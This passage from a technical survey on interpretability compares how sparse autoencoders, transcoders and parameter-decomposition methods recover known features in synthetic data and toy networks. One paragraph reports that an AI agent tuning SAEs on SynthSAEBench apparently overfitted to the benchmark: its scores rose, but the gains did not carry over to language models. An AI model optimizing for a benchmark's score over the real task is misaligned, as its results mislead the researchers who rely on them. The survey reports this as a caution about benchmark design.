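$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i\, c_i\, f_i ,$$

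where $z_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ fires and 0 if it doesn't.

In the simplest generators, every feature fires independently. Real features probably don't, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a generator with related features. For each activation, it draws one normally distributed number per feature and switches the feature on if the number exceeds a threshold. A feature fires 40% of the time with a threshold of 0.25 and 0.05% of the time with a threshold of 3.29. If the numbers for two features are correlated, the features tend to fire together. The generator then applies a hierarchy, in which a feature such as "golden retriever" switches off whenever its parent "dog" is off, and only one of a parent's children can fire at a time.

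### Scoring directions and firing

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures whether an SAE has learned the right directions. It is a stricter variant of mean max cosine similarity. It pairs each latent direction $d_j$ with a different feature so that the total similarity is as high as possible, then averages over the pairs:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)} \sum_{(i,j)\ \text{paired}} |\,d_j \cdot f_i\,| ,$$

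where $L$ is the number of latents and all vectors have length 1. If there are fewer latents than features, the features left without a partner do not lower the score.

F1 measures whether a latent fires at the right times. Precision $P$ is the share of the latent's firings that occur when the feature is present. Recall $R$ is the share of the feature's occurrences when the latent fires. The score is $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$, which is high only if both are high.

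An SAE can do well on one score and badly on the other. Suppose all features are orthogonal and each is present on 10 tokens out of 100. In one SAE, the latents point exactly along their features, but their thresholds are too high, so each fires on only 2 of its feature's 10 tokens and on no others. In another, each latent fires on exactly the right 10 tokens, but its direction has a component of 0.5 along its own feature and 0.43 along each of four features that have no latent.

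| SAE | MCC | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right directions, thresholds too high | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| Mixed directions, right firing | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Both failures occur in trained SAEs. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a tiny network that stored 22 features in eight dimensions. Even in a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 features had a matching latent (similarity of at least 0.90) that never fired when the feature was present. In a degraded SAE, this happened for 17 features. Some of these failures arise because the network stores two features in opposite directions. The similarity score ignores sign, so a latent for one feature also counts as a perfect match for the other. But latents cannot be negative, so that latent never fires for the second feature.

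The forum post *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* (Chanin, 2026) gives an example of the opposite failure. An SAE with 4,096 latents, trained on data with 16,384 features, reached an F1 of 0.97 but an MCC of only 0.84. Chanin then trained a decoder of the same width on the true firings, and its MCC was still only about 0.87. An SAE with too few latents seems to tilt its directions towards the features it has no latents for, even when its latents fire exactly when they should.

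Reconstruction can also improve while feature recovery gets worse. When Bal raised the number of active latents in a TopK SAE from 4 to 13, the error fell from 0.0106 to 0.0003, while the share of features with a closely matching latent fell from 100% to 11%.

### Results on SynthSAEBench

The standard SynthSAEBench data set has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and about 34 are active in a typical activation. Two thirds of the features belong to 128 hierarchies. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure superposition by taking each feature's highest absolute cosine similarity with any other feature and averaging over features. The average is about 0.15, which they estimate a billion features would produce in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

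They recommend training SAEs with only 4,096 latents, on the assumption that language models also have more features than an SAE has latents. They tested five types, including two that have not come up so far:

- A Matryoshka SAE must reconstruct the activation several times, using its first 128 latents alone, then its first 512, then 2,048, then all 4,096. This pushes common, general features into the earliest latents.
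- A matching pursuit SAE has no separate encoder. It picks the latent direction that best fits the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, picks the best fit for what is left, and repeats this $k$ times.

Matching pursuit explained the most variance but had poor MCC and F1. Matryoshka SAEs explained relatively little variance but recovered the features best, with an MCC of up to 0.78 and an F1 of up to about 0.88. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs fell in between, with similar results. Choosing by reconstruction at equal L0 would again favour an SAE that recovers the features poorly.

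The best F1 was still well below what is possible on this data. Logistic regression probes, which learn from labelled examples of when each feature fires, reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that SAEs perform poorly even when features are linear directions, so the failures of SAEs on language models do not necessarily mean that those models' features are not linear directions. They also argue that an SAE that fails under these favourable conditions is unlikely to work on a real model. Chanin has since used the benchmark to audit evaluation metrics.

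### How matching pursuit reconstructs with the wrong features

Take two active features, $A = (1,0)$ and $B = (0,1)$, and an inactive one, $C = (0.8, 0.6)$. The activation is $A + B = (1,1)$. Its projection onto $C$ is 1.4, larger than its projections of 1 onto $A$ and $B$, so matching pursuit picks $C$ first. This leaves

$$(1,1) - 1.4\,(0.8, 0.6) = (-0.12,\ 0.16).$$

The best fit for the remainder is $B$, with a strength of 0.16. After two steps, the reconstruction captures 99.3% of the activation's squared length, but the code marks $C$ as strongly present and $A$ as absent.

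A TopK SAE whose encoder uses the same three directions would also select $C$ and one of the others, but it would use the original projections as strengths. With $C$ at 1.4 and $A$ at 1, its squared error is 1.28, compared with 0.014 for matching pursuit. Training therefore puts strong pressure on the TopK SAE to change and almost none on the matching pursuit SAE.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256, which makes the features overlap more. As overlap grew, matching pursuit SAEs explained more variance, while the other SAEs explained less. But the MCC and F1 of the matching pursuit SAEs fell. Their encoder was apparently using accidental overlaps between features to improve the reconstruction.

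Repeated refinement doesn't always have this effect. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) introduced BeFOND, which also revises its code in several steps, in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*. Its latents represent features that are either on or off, and a latent that already accounts for part of the activation suppresses others that overlap with it. BeFOND had a higher MCC than the SAEs they compared it with, and the difference grew as overlap increased. They also proved that when features overlap, an encoder that reads each latent from one fixed projection can't, in general, compute the exact probability that a feature is present. The proof covers ReLU, JumpReLU and BatchTopK with a fixed threshold, but not TopK, where each latent competes with all the others.

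### A harder test with 3,200 features

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler generator, with 3,200 random features in 100 dimensions that fired independently, about 20 at a time. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, both matching the data. All features fired equally often in one version of the test, while in the other their firing rates ranged from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 316,000.

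With equal rates, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features. With unequal rates, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered only 7–9%.

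When features fire at unequal rates, the percentages recovered are low partly because most features are rare. The SAEs mainly recovered the most frequent features, and the most frequent 7–9% account for 50–59% of all firings. An SAE that misses most features may therefore still capture half of those that fire in a typical activation. Rarity doesn't explain the poor results with equal rates, where all features fire equally often.

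The test also has much more superposition than SynthSAEBench. By the same measure, its features overlap by about 0.37 on average, compared with 0.15. Suppose an SAE had all 3,200 directions and scored each feature by projecting the activation onto its direction. An active feature would score about 1, but overlap with the other active features would add random noise of about 0.46 to every score. Some of the 3,180 inactive features would score highly by chance, so only about 7 of the top 20 scores would belong to active features. Korznikov and colleagues scored only directions, and even the TopK SAE's near-perfect directions would not give accurate firing with such an encoder.

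They expect more realistic data to be even harder, because real features are correlated and theirs are independent. Correlation does add difficulty, but their features overlap so much that their test may already be harder than one on a real model. The features in SynthSAEBench are correlated, yet simple probes detect them almost perfectly.

### Random baselines on language models

For language models, Korznikov and colleagues turned to a different kind of control. They trained SAEs with some of the weights held at or near random values and asked whether standard evaluations could tell them from fully trained ones:

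- A frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training, while the encoder learns.
- A soft-frozen decoder can move its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- A frozen encoder keeps its random reading directions, while the thresholds and decoder learn.

The table gives their results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Sparse probing here uses the single best latent for each concept. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language spoken there.

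| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

They also had one language model describe each latent and another use the description to predict when the latent fires. On this test, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the trained SAE scored 0.90, while guessing would score 0.5. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports a related failure. SAEs trained on transformers with random weights often got similar interpretability and reconstruction scores to SAEs trained on trained transformers.

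Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, citing a baseline score of 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. But the two baseline scores come from different baselines. The 0.69 is from the frozen decoder, which is far behind the trained SAE on editing, and the 0.73 is from the soft-frozen decoder, which is further behind on probing than the frozen decoder is. Across two types of SAE and three layers, the trained SAE was significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

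The editing scores also need a different baseline. The score averages success at changing the target fact with success at preserving the others, so an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen SAE explained no variance and had chance-level probing accuracy, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. That gap is too small to separate good SAEs from bad ones in that layer. In the Gemma layer above, where the range is wider, the frozen decoder's 0.55 is only about a quarter of the way from 0.5 to the trained SAE's score.

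The baselines are also less random than their names suggest. Both frozen-decoder versions have a trained encoder, which can learn when each latent should fire. Probing and the description test depend only on when latents fire, so an SAE with random directions can do well on them, like the SAE with mixed directions and perfect F1 in the earlier example. A soft-frozen direction can also change during training, because a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point leaves a perpendicular component of up to 0.6 that training can set. Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.95, which reduces this component to at most 0.31. Probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing from 0.73 to 0.68, so most of each score doesn't depend on this freedom.

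The frozen encoder is a stricter test of firing, and its probing score of 0.64 is still well above chance. With tens of thousands of random latents, some will correlate with almost any concept, and the evaluation selects the best one. The result is good evidence for the paper's narrower claim that passing these evaluations doesn't show that an SAE has found meaningful features. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing the evaluations, not judging SAEs.

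There seems to be no dedicated published rebuttal as of early December 2026, but two later papers used similar baselines. In *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, Noël (2026) found that switching off a latent had about 1.2 times as much effect in a trained SAE as in a soft-frozen one, though the result depended on how tightly the baseline was frozen. Noël also showed that dropping special tokens or dividing by the size of the intervention can each reverse the result of such a comparison, and papers rarely report either choice. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) studied a vision model and found that SAEs with random decoders had more active latents than trained ones but still left more variance unexplained in every setting. This supports reconstruction as a minimum requirement, but it doesn't show that the model itself uses the trained directions.

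### When the generator suits the method

Every generator has built-in assumptions, and some may match one method's sparsity surrogate or form. In the test by Korznikov and colleagues, the number of active features stays close to 20, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, which suits a TopK SAE with $k = 20$ almost exactly. On real text, the number of features probably varies from token to token, so a fixed $k$ could be a handicap. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its hard limit on active latents. They also note that TopK had no comparable advantage on Gemma, where its frozen versions stayed competitive with the trained one, and they regard the synthetic result as a product of the simplified setup. But the Gemma test has no true features to recover, so it can't show directly whether TopK's directions were better there.

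SynthSAEBench may favour other methods. Its hierarchies resemble what Matryoshka SAEs are designed to find, and the published variations deepen the hierarchy but never remove it. Its features also fire at fairly constant strength, which suits BeFOND's on-or-off latents. That can't explain all of BeFOND's success, because BeFOND also led on causal editing with Gemma-2-2B, scoring 0.83 against 0.75 for the best SAE given the same amount of training data. All these generators add features as straight directions, so none tests concepts that lie on a circle or the other geometries that Hindupur and colleagues found some encoders miss.

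Repeated tuning on one generator creates a further bias. Chanin had an AI agent, Claude Opus 4.6, run experiments to raise SAE scores on SynthSAEBench, and F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.97. One of the agent's improvements was an encoder that refines its code over a few steps. With more than three steps, the SAE explained more variance but tracked the features less well. On language models, the new encoder broke at its original step size, and at smaller ones its effect was hard to tell from noise. Chanin suspects that the agent had partly fitted the SAE to the benchmark's data.

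### Varying the generator

The remedy is to change one assumption of the generator at a time, retrain every method and report where the ranking flips. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did this for superposition, the strength and rank of correlations, firing rates, variation in firing strength and depth of hierarchy. Matryoshka SAEs generally kept their lead in recovery. The one clear exception was that ordinary L1 SAEs had the best MCC when firing strengths varied widely, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could not explain. In the same tests, F1 fell for every SAE because weak firings are hard to tell from interference.

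Rankings can also flip when the generator stays the same. Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four SAEs on SynthSAEBench, and Matryoshka came last.

| Data | Methods compared | Best at recovering directions |
|---|---|---|
| SynthSAEBench, standard | L1, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka, matching pursuit | Matryoshka |
| SynthSAEBench, widely varying strengths | The same five | L1 |
| SynthSAEBench, as run by Korznikov and colleagues | TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | TopK |
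| 3,200 independent features | TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | TopK |

TopK's first place doesn't contradict Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results, because they didn't test it. The papers do conflict on Matryoshka SAEs, which ranked first for Chanin and Garriga-Alonso and last for Korznikov and colleagues. Korznikov and colleagues kept the training settings from their own test, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adjusted theirs to the benchmark and gave Matryoshka SAEs a special loss term to keep latents from dying. The two groups also used different scores, since mean max cosine similarity lets several features share one latent and MCC doesn't. Korznikov and colleagues tested L0 values of 20 and 100, neither close to the true value of 34. Any of these differences might explain the reversal, so a report on a synthetic test needs to give the training recipe and the score along with the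 generator.

In this run, TopK kept its lead on data with hierarchy and correlation, and at values of $k$ that didn't match the true number of active features, so a matching count is unlikely to be the whole explanation for its success. A direct test would keep an average of 20 active features but give half the activations 5 and the other half 35. If TopK's lead disappeared, that would mean its success depends on the number of active features being nearly constant.

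Some generators should be kept out of development to guard against tuning. Chanin plans a suite of artificial data sets with different properties for this purpose. A commenter on the post suggested also having a second AI agent search, within reasonable limits, for generator settings where a new SAE does worse than existing ones.

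## Small networks with known mechanisms

Artificial activations have known features, but no network produced them, so they can't be used to test transcoders, which imitate a layer, or parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights. To test these methods against a known answer, researchers need a network whose mechanisms they know. They can train a small network on a task so simple that it has few solutions, set the weights by hand, or choose an architecture that makes the mechanisms visible.

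It is easier to know what a small network computes than how its weights compute it. Researchers agree on what several of the networks below compute, but not on which mechanisms they use.

### Recovering the columns of a matrix

Much of the evidence comes from two predecessors of VPD. Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), introduced in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, splits a network into components that each have as many weights as the whole network. It uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output on each input, keeps the $k$ components with the largest estimates, and trains their sum to reproduce the output. Another loss trains all the components to add up to the original weights, and a third penalizes any component that uses more ranks or layers than it needs.

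*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD; Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced these full-size components with rank-one subcomponents, and the gradient estimates with trained causal importances. SPD works much like VPD but removes unneeded subcomponents by random amounts, without an adversary.

Both groups started with the toy model of superposition, the network that stores five features in two dimensions as a pentagon. It computes

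$$\hat{x} = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top} W x + b),$$

where $W$ compresses the features and $W^{\top}$ reads them back. If only the third feature is present, the input multiplies only the third column of $W$, and setting the other columns to zero barely changes the output. The true mechanisms are therefore taken to be five matrices, each with one column of $W$ and zeros elsewhere. Each has rank one, and they add up to $W$. Standard factorizations such as singular value decomposition cannot find them, because they return at most two parts for a matrix of rank two.

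Two scores measure how well the parts recover the columns of $W$. Mean max cosine similarity compares their directions. The mean length ratio divides the length of each column's best match by the column's length, so a part that points in the right direction but is 10% too short scores 1 on direction and 0.9 on length.

| Network | APD, direction | APD, length | SPD, direction | SPD, length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
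| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

APD's components point in the right directions but are too short. They still sum to $W$, so other components have to make up the missing length, and these end up containing traces of mechanisms that aren't their own. APD's simplicity penalty probably causes this because it falls when a component's weights get smaller, much as an L1 penalty causes shrinkage in SAEs. SPD's penalty applies to causal importances and doesn't depend on the size of the weights, and its components have almost exactly the right length.

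APD is also hard to tune. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, it recovers the true mechanisms only for a very narrow range of settings, and it is most sensitive to $k$, the expected number of active components per input. Researchers can choose $k$ for a toy model because they control how many features are present, but nobody has that information for a language model. The smaller network also needed a change to how APD estimates importance, and this change did not help elsewhere. APD's scores were therefore obtained with some knowledge of the answer.

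Bushnaq and colleagues then made the test harder by inserting an identity matrix $I$ between the two steps, which leaves the function unchanged:

$$\hat{x} = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top} I\, W x + b).$$

The researchers expected one subcomponent per feature in $W$ and, in the two-dimensional case, two subcomponents in $I$ that are active on almost every input. SPD found these seven, and the spare subcomponents shrank to almost nothing. APD failed on this network. The researchers argue that a transcoder trained on the identity step could keep learning more specialized latents to reduce the number active at once, but they did not train one.

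### Residual MLPs with a less certain answer

The next network has 100 input features, each embedded as a random unit vector $e_i$ in a residual stream of width 1,000. One MLP with 50 neurons reads from the stream and writes back to it. Training asks for

$$y_i = x_i + \text{ReLU}(x_i)$$

for every feature, so the network has to approximate 100 ReLU functions with half as many neurons. It spreads each function over several neurons, and most neurons serve several functions.

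To score a decomposition, researchers multiply how strongly neuron $n$ reads feature $i$ by how strongly it writes to output $i$:

$$c_{i,n} = (W_{\text{in}}\, e_i)_n \,(e_i^{\top} W_{\text{out}})_n .$$

They computed this pattern for the original network and for the learned part that best matched each function. Both methods split the input matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ into 100 parts, one per function, with patterns close to the original network's. APD's contributions were again too small. Some of APD's parts also partly computed a second function, so removing a supposedly unrelated part sometimes damaged the output.

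The methods give different results for the output matrix $W_{\text{out}}$. APD split it into about 100 parts, one per function. SPD found 50 subcomponents that switch on together, which amounts to a single mechanism of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues say they were at first unsure which result to expect. They now favour SPD's and attribute APD's to a poor choice of $k$, because SPD's parts match the original computation better and do not mix functions.

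SPD's result depends on a setting too, the strength of its penalty on causal importance. When the penalty was too strong, SPD also split $W_{\text{out}}$ into roughly one subcomponent per function. That split had a high reconstruction error, which is a reason to reject it even without knowing the true mechanism. But then the results of decomposition help determine which mechanism counts as correct, so agreement with that mechanism is weak evidence that the method works.

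The result for $W_{\text{in}}$ also has a simpler explanation. A hundred random vectors in 1,000 dimensions are almost certainly linearly independent, so there exist 100 rank-one matrices that each respond to one feature, ignore the rest, and together reproduce what $W_{\text{in}}$ does to the features. Critics of SPD have made this point. Finding these matrices by gradient descent is a point in SPD's favor, but the features have enough dimensions at this step to be linearly independent, which they do not in the two-dimensional case.

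There is a deeper problem with the network itself. The embedding vectors overlap slightly, so the residual stream carries a little of every other input to each output:

$$e_i^{\top}\sum_j x_j e_j = x_i + \sum_{j \ne i} (e_i^{\top} e_j)\, x_j .$$

To reach its target, the MLP has to produce $\text{ReLU}(x_i)$ and cancel the sum on the right. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat et al., 2025) reports experiments that weighted these two tasks separately in training. The network's advantage over one that computes only 50 of the functions grew with the size of the sum, an accidental mixing term, and vanished without it. The network is therefore probably not squeezing 100 ReLU functions into 50 neurons, as its designers had supposed. SPD's parts still describe how the weights respond to each input, but the list of 100 functions is no longer a reliable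 account of the mechanisms.

Deeper versions spread the neurons over two or three MLPs to test whether a method can find mechanisms that cross layers. With two layers, APD more often put two functions into one component. SPD found the expected parts for two and three layers, though the results depended on the random seed. In the two-layer network, SPD's neuron contributions were slightly too large, for reasons the researchers did not understand.

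### Known circuits in other networks

In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) trained a two-layer transformer on sequences in which a special token appears twice, once at a random position and once at the end. The network has to predict the token that followed the first appearance. With one attention head per layer, it must do this in two steps. First, attention at the position after the first special token copies in information about the preceding token. Then attention at the final position uses that information to locate the earlier position and copies the identity of the token there.

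SPD found one subcomponent in each of the five matrices that direct this process, and 11 in the matrix that carries the copied token's identity. The larger number makes sense because that matrix has to distinguish 128 possible tokens. The subcomponents were active mainly at the positions where the two steps happen. The task determines the route information takes but not how the weights divide into subcomponents, and Christensen and Smith acknowledge that ground truth is hard to establish even for toy transformers. Their evidence that the subcomponents are right comes largely from ablation tests, which SPD is trained to pass.

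Local loss landscape decomposition (L3D) looks for directions in weight space that can reconstruct the gradient of a measure of how far the output departs from a baseline, using only a few directions for each input. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) tested L3D on a series of increasingly difficult toy models with well-defined subnetworks, and it recovered the subnetworks almost perfectly. But a gradient describes only small changes, whereas SPD tests what happens when a part is removed completely. A direction could pass one test and fail the other, so recovering subnetworks with L3D does not show that the same network contains the kind of part SPD looks for.

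### Whether mechanisms have to add up

APD, SPD and VPD are all designed to find parts that sum to the network's weights. L3D and transcoders don't require this. Whether real mechanisms sum to the weights is disputed, and for some toy networks the answer affects which mechanisms count as correct.

Take a matrix that multiplies every two-dimensional vector by 5, and suppose the network stores three features in directions $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$, spaced 120 degrees apart. A natural idea is to give each feature its own piece, $5 v_i v_i^{\top}$, which handles that feature correctly by itself. But

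$$5\,(v_1v_1^{\top} + v_2v_2^{\top} + v_3v_3^{\top}) = \begin{pmatrix} 7.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 7.5 \end{pmatrix},$$

which is one and a half times the original matrix. Shrinking each piece by a third corrects the sum, but a single piece then multiplies its feature by only 3.33.

Parameter decomposition treats the whole matrix as one mechanism of rank two, as SPD did with the hidden identity. Defenders of the approach argue that this is right because no change to the weights could affect one feature alone. Since $v_1 = -v_2 - v_3$, any matrix that maps $v_2$ and $v_3$ to the same outputs as before must also map $v_1$ to the same output as before. A $2\times 2$ matrix has only four weights, so it cannot hold a separate mechanism for each of unlimited features.

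Critics find this answer uninformative because it tells the reader nothing about the three features that pass through the layer, and a single rank-50 mechanism in $W_{\text{out}}$ does not show where each function's result goes. Defenders reply that a network would write its results very noisily if it split $W_{\text{out}}$ by function, so it does better to use the matrix as one fixed map. Part of this dispute is about whether an explanation should list the things a network represents or the pieces of its weights that someone could change independently.

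In a nonlinear layer, removing the weights that serve one mechanism may disturb another, because a ReLU neuron's response to one input depends on whether the other inputs push it above or below its threshold. A weaker requirement would be that some set of weights implements each combination of mechanisms, such as A alone, or A and B without C. Parameter decomposition also requires each of these sets to be a sum of parts drawn from the same fixed collection.

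Existing hand-built designs for computing in superposition satisfy the stronger requirement, but nobody has yet shown that a trained network computes in superposition this way. The 100-function MLP had looked like the best candidate until its accidental mixing was discovered. The toy model of superposition is a weak test because each entry of $W$ belongs to exactly one mechanism.

The choice of answer key can determine the result of a comparison between families of methods in advance. For the identity matrix, a transcoder with one latent per feature is scored as wrong if the key lists one mechanism of rank two, while SPD is scored as wrong if the key lists five features passing through.

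### Eight pieces for 64 circuits

Even when researchers agree on a network's correct parts, a different set of parts can minimize a proxy objective. *Ping pong computation in superposition* describes a hand-built network that holds many small circuits and runs exactly one of them on each input. The network divides each layer's neurons into blocks and passes the data back and forth between two of them. A large negative bias keeps every other block inactive, so the chosen circuit runs without interference.

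In the version that Bushnaq and colleagues discuss in the VPD paper, layers of width 21 hold 64 rank-one circuits, in groups of eight that share the same source or target neurons. The simplest picture is an $8 \times 8$ table of weights, with one circuit per entry. The eight entries in a column all read from the same neuron, so together they are still a rank-one matrix:

$$u_1 v^{\top} + u_2 v^{\top} + \dots + u_8 v^{\top} = (u_1 + \dots + u_8)\, v^{\top}.$$

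A decomposition can therefore use 64 correct subcomponents or eight merged ones. In both cases, exactly one subcomponent is important on each input, so the penalty on causal importance is the same. The ablation test does not distinguish between them either, because a column's unused circuits write to neurons that the negative bias has silenced, so leaving those circuits on does no harm.

The merged version is sparse and accurate, but each of its parts serves eight unrelated functions. This is the theoretical reason for VPD's penalty on frequent use. If the 64 circuits share a batch of 32,768 tokens equally, each correct subcomponent is important on 512 tokens and each merged one on 4,096. The penalty described earlier is then about 5.5 per use for the correct version and 7 for the merged one. The extra term therefore favours the correct version here, though Bushnaq and colleagues say they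 are not confident that it is the best measure of simplicity.

### A transcoder that memorizes

A wrong answer can also beat the right one outright. This happened in Olah's absolute-value layer, where a transcoder memorized a repeated input. The true mechanism is

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

The repeated input was $p = (1,1,1,0,0,\dots)$, and the memorizing latent has the form

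$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p^{\top}x - b).$$

For example, with $\lambda = b = \tfrac12$, this latent outputs exactly $p$ when the input is $p$ and stays off when only one of the three coordinates is present. It replaces three active latents with one on 5% of inputs, which lowers the average L0 by about 0.1. The ordinary latents for those three coordinates rotated so that they no longer fired on $p$.

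The error shows up on inputs that were rare in training. If the first two coordinates are 1 and the third is 0, the example latent adds $\tfrac12$ to all three outputs, including one that should stay at zero.

Memorization requires a repeated input in the training data and a loss that rewards sparse activity. Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the sparsity penalty and found that memorization depended on their product, so a stronger penalty makes up for less repetition. Neither condition is unusual, since text from the web contains many repeated passages and transcoders always train under some sparsity pressure. However, a language model may have memorized a passage itself, and in that case a latent for the passage would be faithful.

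Derivatives reveal the difference where outputs do not. At $p$, the true layer and the example latent give the same output, but their Jacobians, the tables of how each output changes with each input, are different. For the first three coordinates they are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12&\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\ \tfrac12&\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\ \tfrac12&\tfrac12&\tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}.$$

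Olah added a loss that penalizes this difference, using random vectors to estimate it with little compute. The memorizing latent disappeared, but the remaining latents were still slightly rotated. In principle, a transcoder could satisfy the new loss with latents that have large weights but barely activate. An exact match may also be undesirable in a real model, because superposition adds many small entries to the Jacobian that reflect interference.

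The example shows that a layerwise transcoder can be unfaithful, but Olah built it to produce the failure, so it gives no estimate of how often this happens in practice.

### A language model with known neurons

Toy tasks leave open whether results carry over to text. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer language model on simple children's stories with MLPs that keep only their $K$ largest activations:

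$$\text{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}}\,\text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}\,x)\big).$$

Their main model has 8,192 neurons per layer, of which eight are active on each token, so the output is a sum of eight known vectors, the columns of $V_{\text{out}}$ that belong to the active neurons. Knowing which neurons are active doesn't guarantee that they mean anything, so the researchers checked this separately. A language model that used short descriptions of the neurons to predict when they fire was right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary transformer with the same loss. For 15 of 16 prompts, 50 or fewer neurons recovered at least 95% of the model's probability for the expected next word.

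They then trained an SAE on the MLP output of the third of the five layers and a transcoder on the same MLP, each with 8,192 latents, eight of them active at a time. The transcoder's writing directions had a mean max cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true output vectors, compared with 0.465 for the SAE's decoder. The transcoder's normalized error was also lower, at about 0.01 compared with 0.04.

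Neither score is close to perfect recovery. The residual stream has only 256 dimensions, so the best match for a given vector among 8,192 random directions has a similarity of about 0.24. The SAE is less than a third of the way from that chance level to a perfect score. The transcoder also falls well short, even though the data, dictionary size and sparsity all match its assumptions. Rare neurons may explain part of the shortfall, because the score counts every neuron equally while reconstruction error mostly reflects the ones that fire often. Weighting the score by how often each neuron fires would show how much they contribute.

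A TopK network could give TopK methods an advantage, and here the transcoder benefits most. It has exactly the same form as the layer it imitates, so it could in principle copy the layer without error. Korznikov and colleagues varied the sparsity of both methods to test whether this advantage explained the gap between them.

| Sparsity method | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, 8 active (matches the model) | 0.709 | 0.464 |
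| TopK, 4 active | 0.661 | 0.378 |
| TopK, 16 active | 0.720 | 0.469 |
| BatchTopK, 8 active on average | 0.701 | 0.411 |
| Matryoshka, 8 active | 0.559 | 0.365 |

The transcoder led by a factor of at least 1.5 every time, so an exact match in the selection rule does not fully explain its lead. But every version still fixes the number of active latents, at least on average, and none uses an L1 penalty or learned JumpReLU thresholds. All the transcoders also share the layer's basic form of a linear reading step, a nonlinearity and a linear writing step.

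The SAE also has an advantage, since the output is a sparse, nonnegative sum of fixed vectors, as SAEs assume. Its poor score therefore shows that a good sparse reconstruction of an activation can fail to identify the vectors that produced it, even when such vectors exist. The transcoders' lead over SAEs is weaker evidence of how transcoders would do on a layer with a different form, and the study did not test parameter decomposition.

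Korznikov and colleagues also trained an ordinary dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer. Most of each dense neuron's activity came from about 150 sparse neurons, and its weights resembled a weighted average of those neurons' weights, with a cosine similarity of about 0.6. For a harder test, one could decompose this dense MLP with each method and see which recovers the sparse neurons. The ground truth would be less certain, since the dense MLP had a normalized error of 0.078 and might have learned a different way of computing the same outputs.

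### A partial reference inside GPT-2

Researchers have no complete list of the mechanisms in ordinary language models, but they understand a few behaviours well enough to build a partial one. One candidate is the task that Cao and colleagues traced in GPT-2 small, in which the model completes a sentence about Mary and John with the name that has appeared only once. A few attributes describe each prompt, including which name is repeated, which is not, and the order of the names.

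A supervised dictionary has one vector for each value of each attribute. To get the vector for "the repeated name is John", for instance, a researcher can average the activations over prompts with that property and subtract the average over all prompts. The dictionary is a reasonable standard for SAEs only if these vectors can replace the model's activations on the task, and if swapping one vector for another changes the model's behaviour as expected.

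Such a standard could expose failures that reconstruction error does not reveal. An SAE might have no latent for an attribute the model uses, because another attribute has a larger effect on the activations. It might also split a binary attribute into many latents.

The reference would come from a real model trained on real text, unlike one from a toy network. But it would cover one narrow task, and people would have to choose the attributes. A dictionary that divides the same information differently could control the model just as well and still score poorly. The supervised vectors also describe what the activations contain, so they are a better standard for SAEs than for methods meant to find the computation.

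### Who chooses the network

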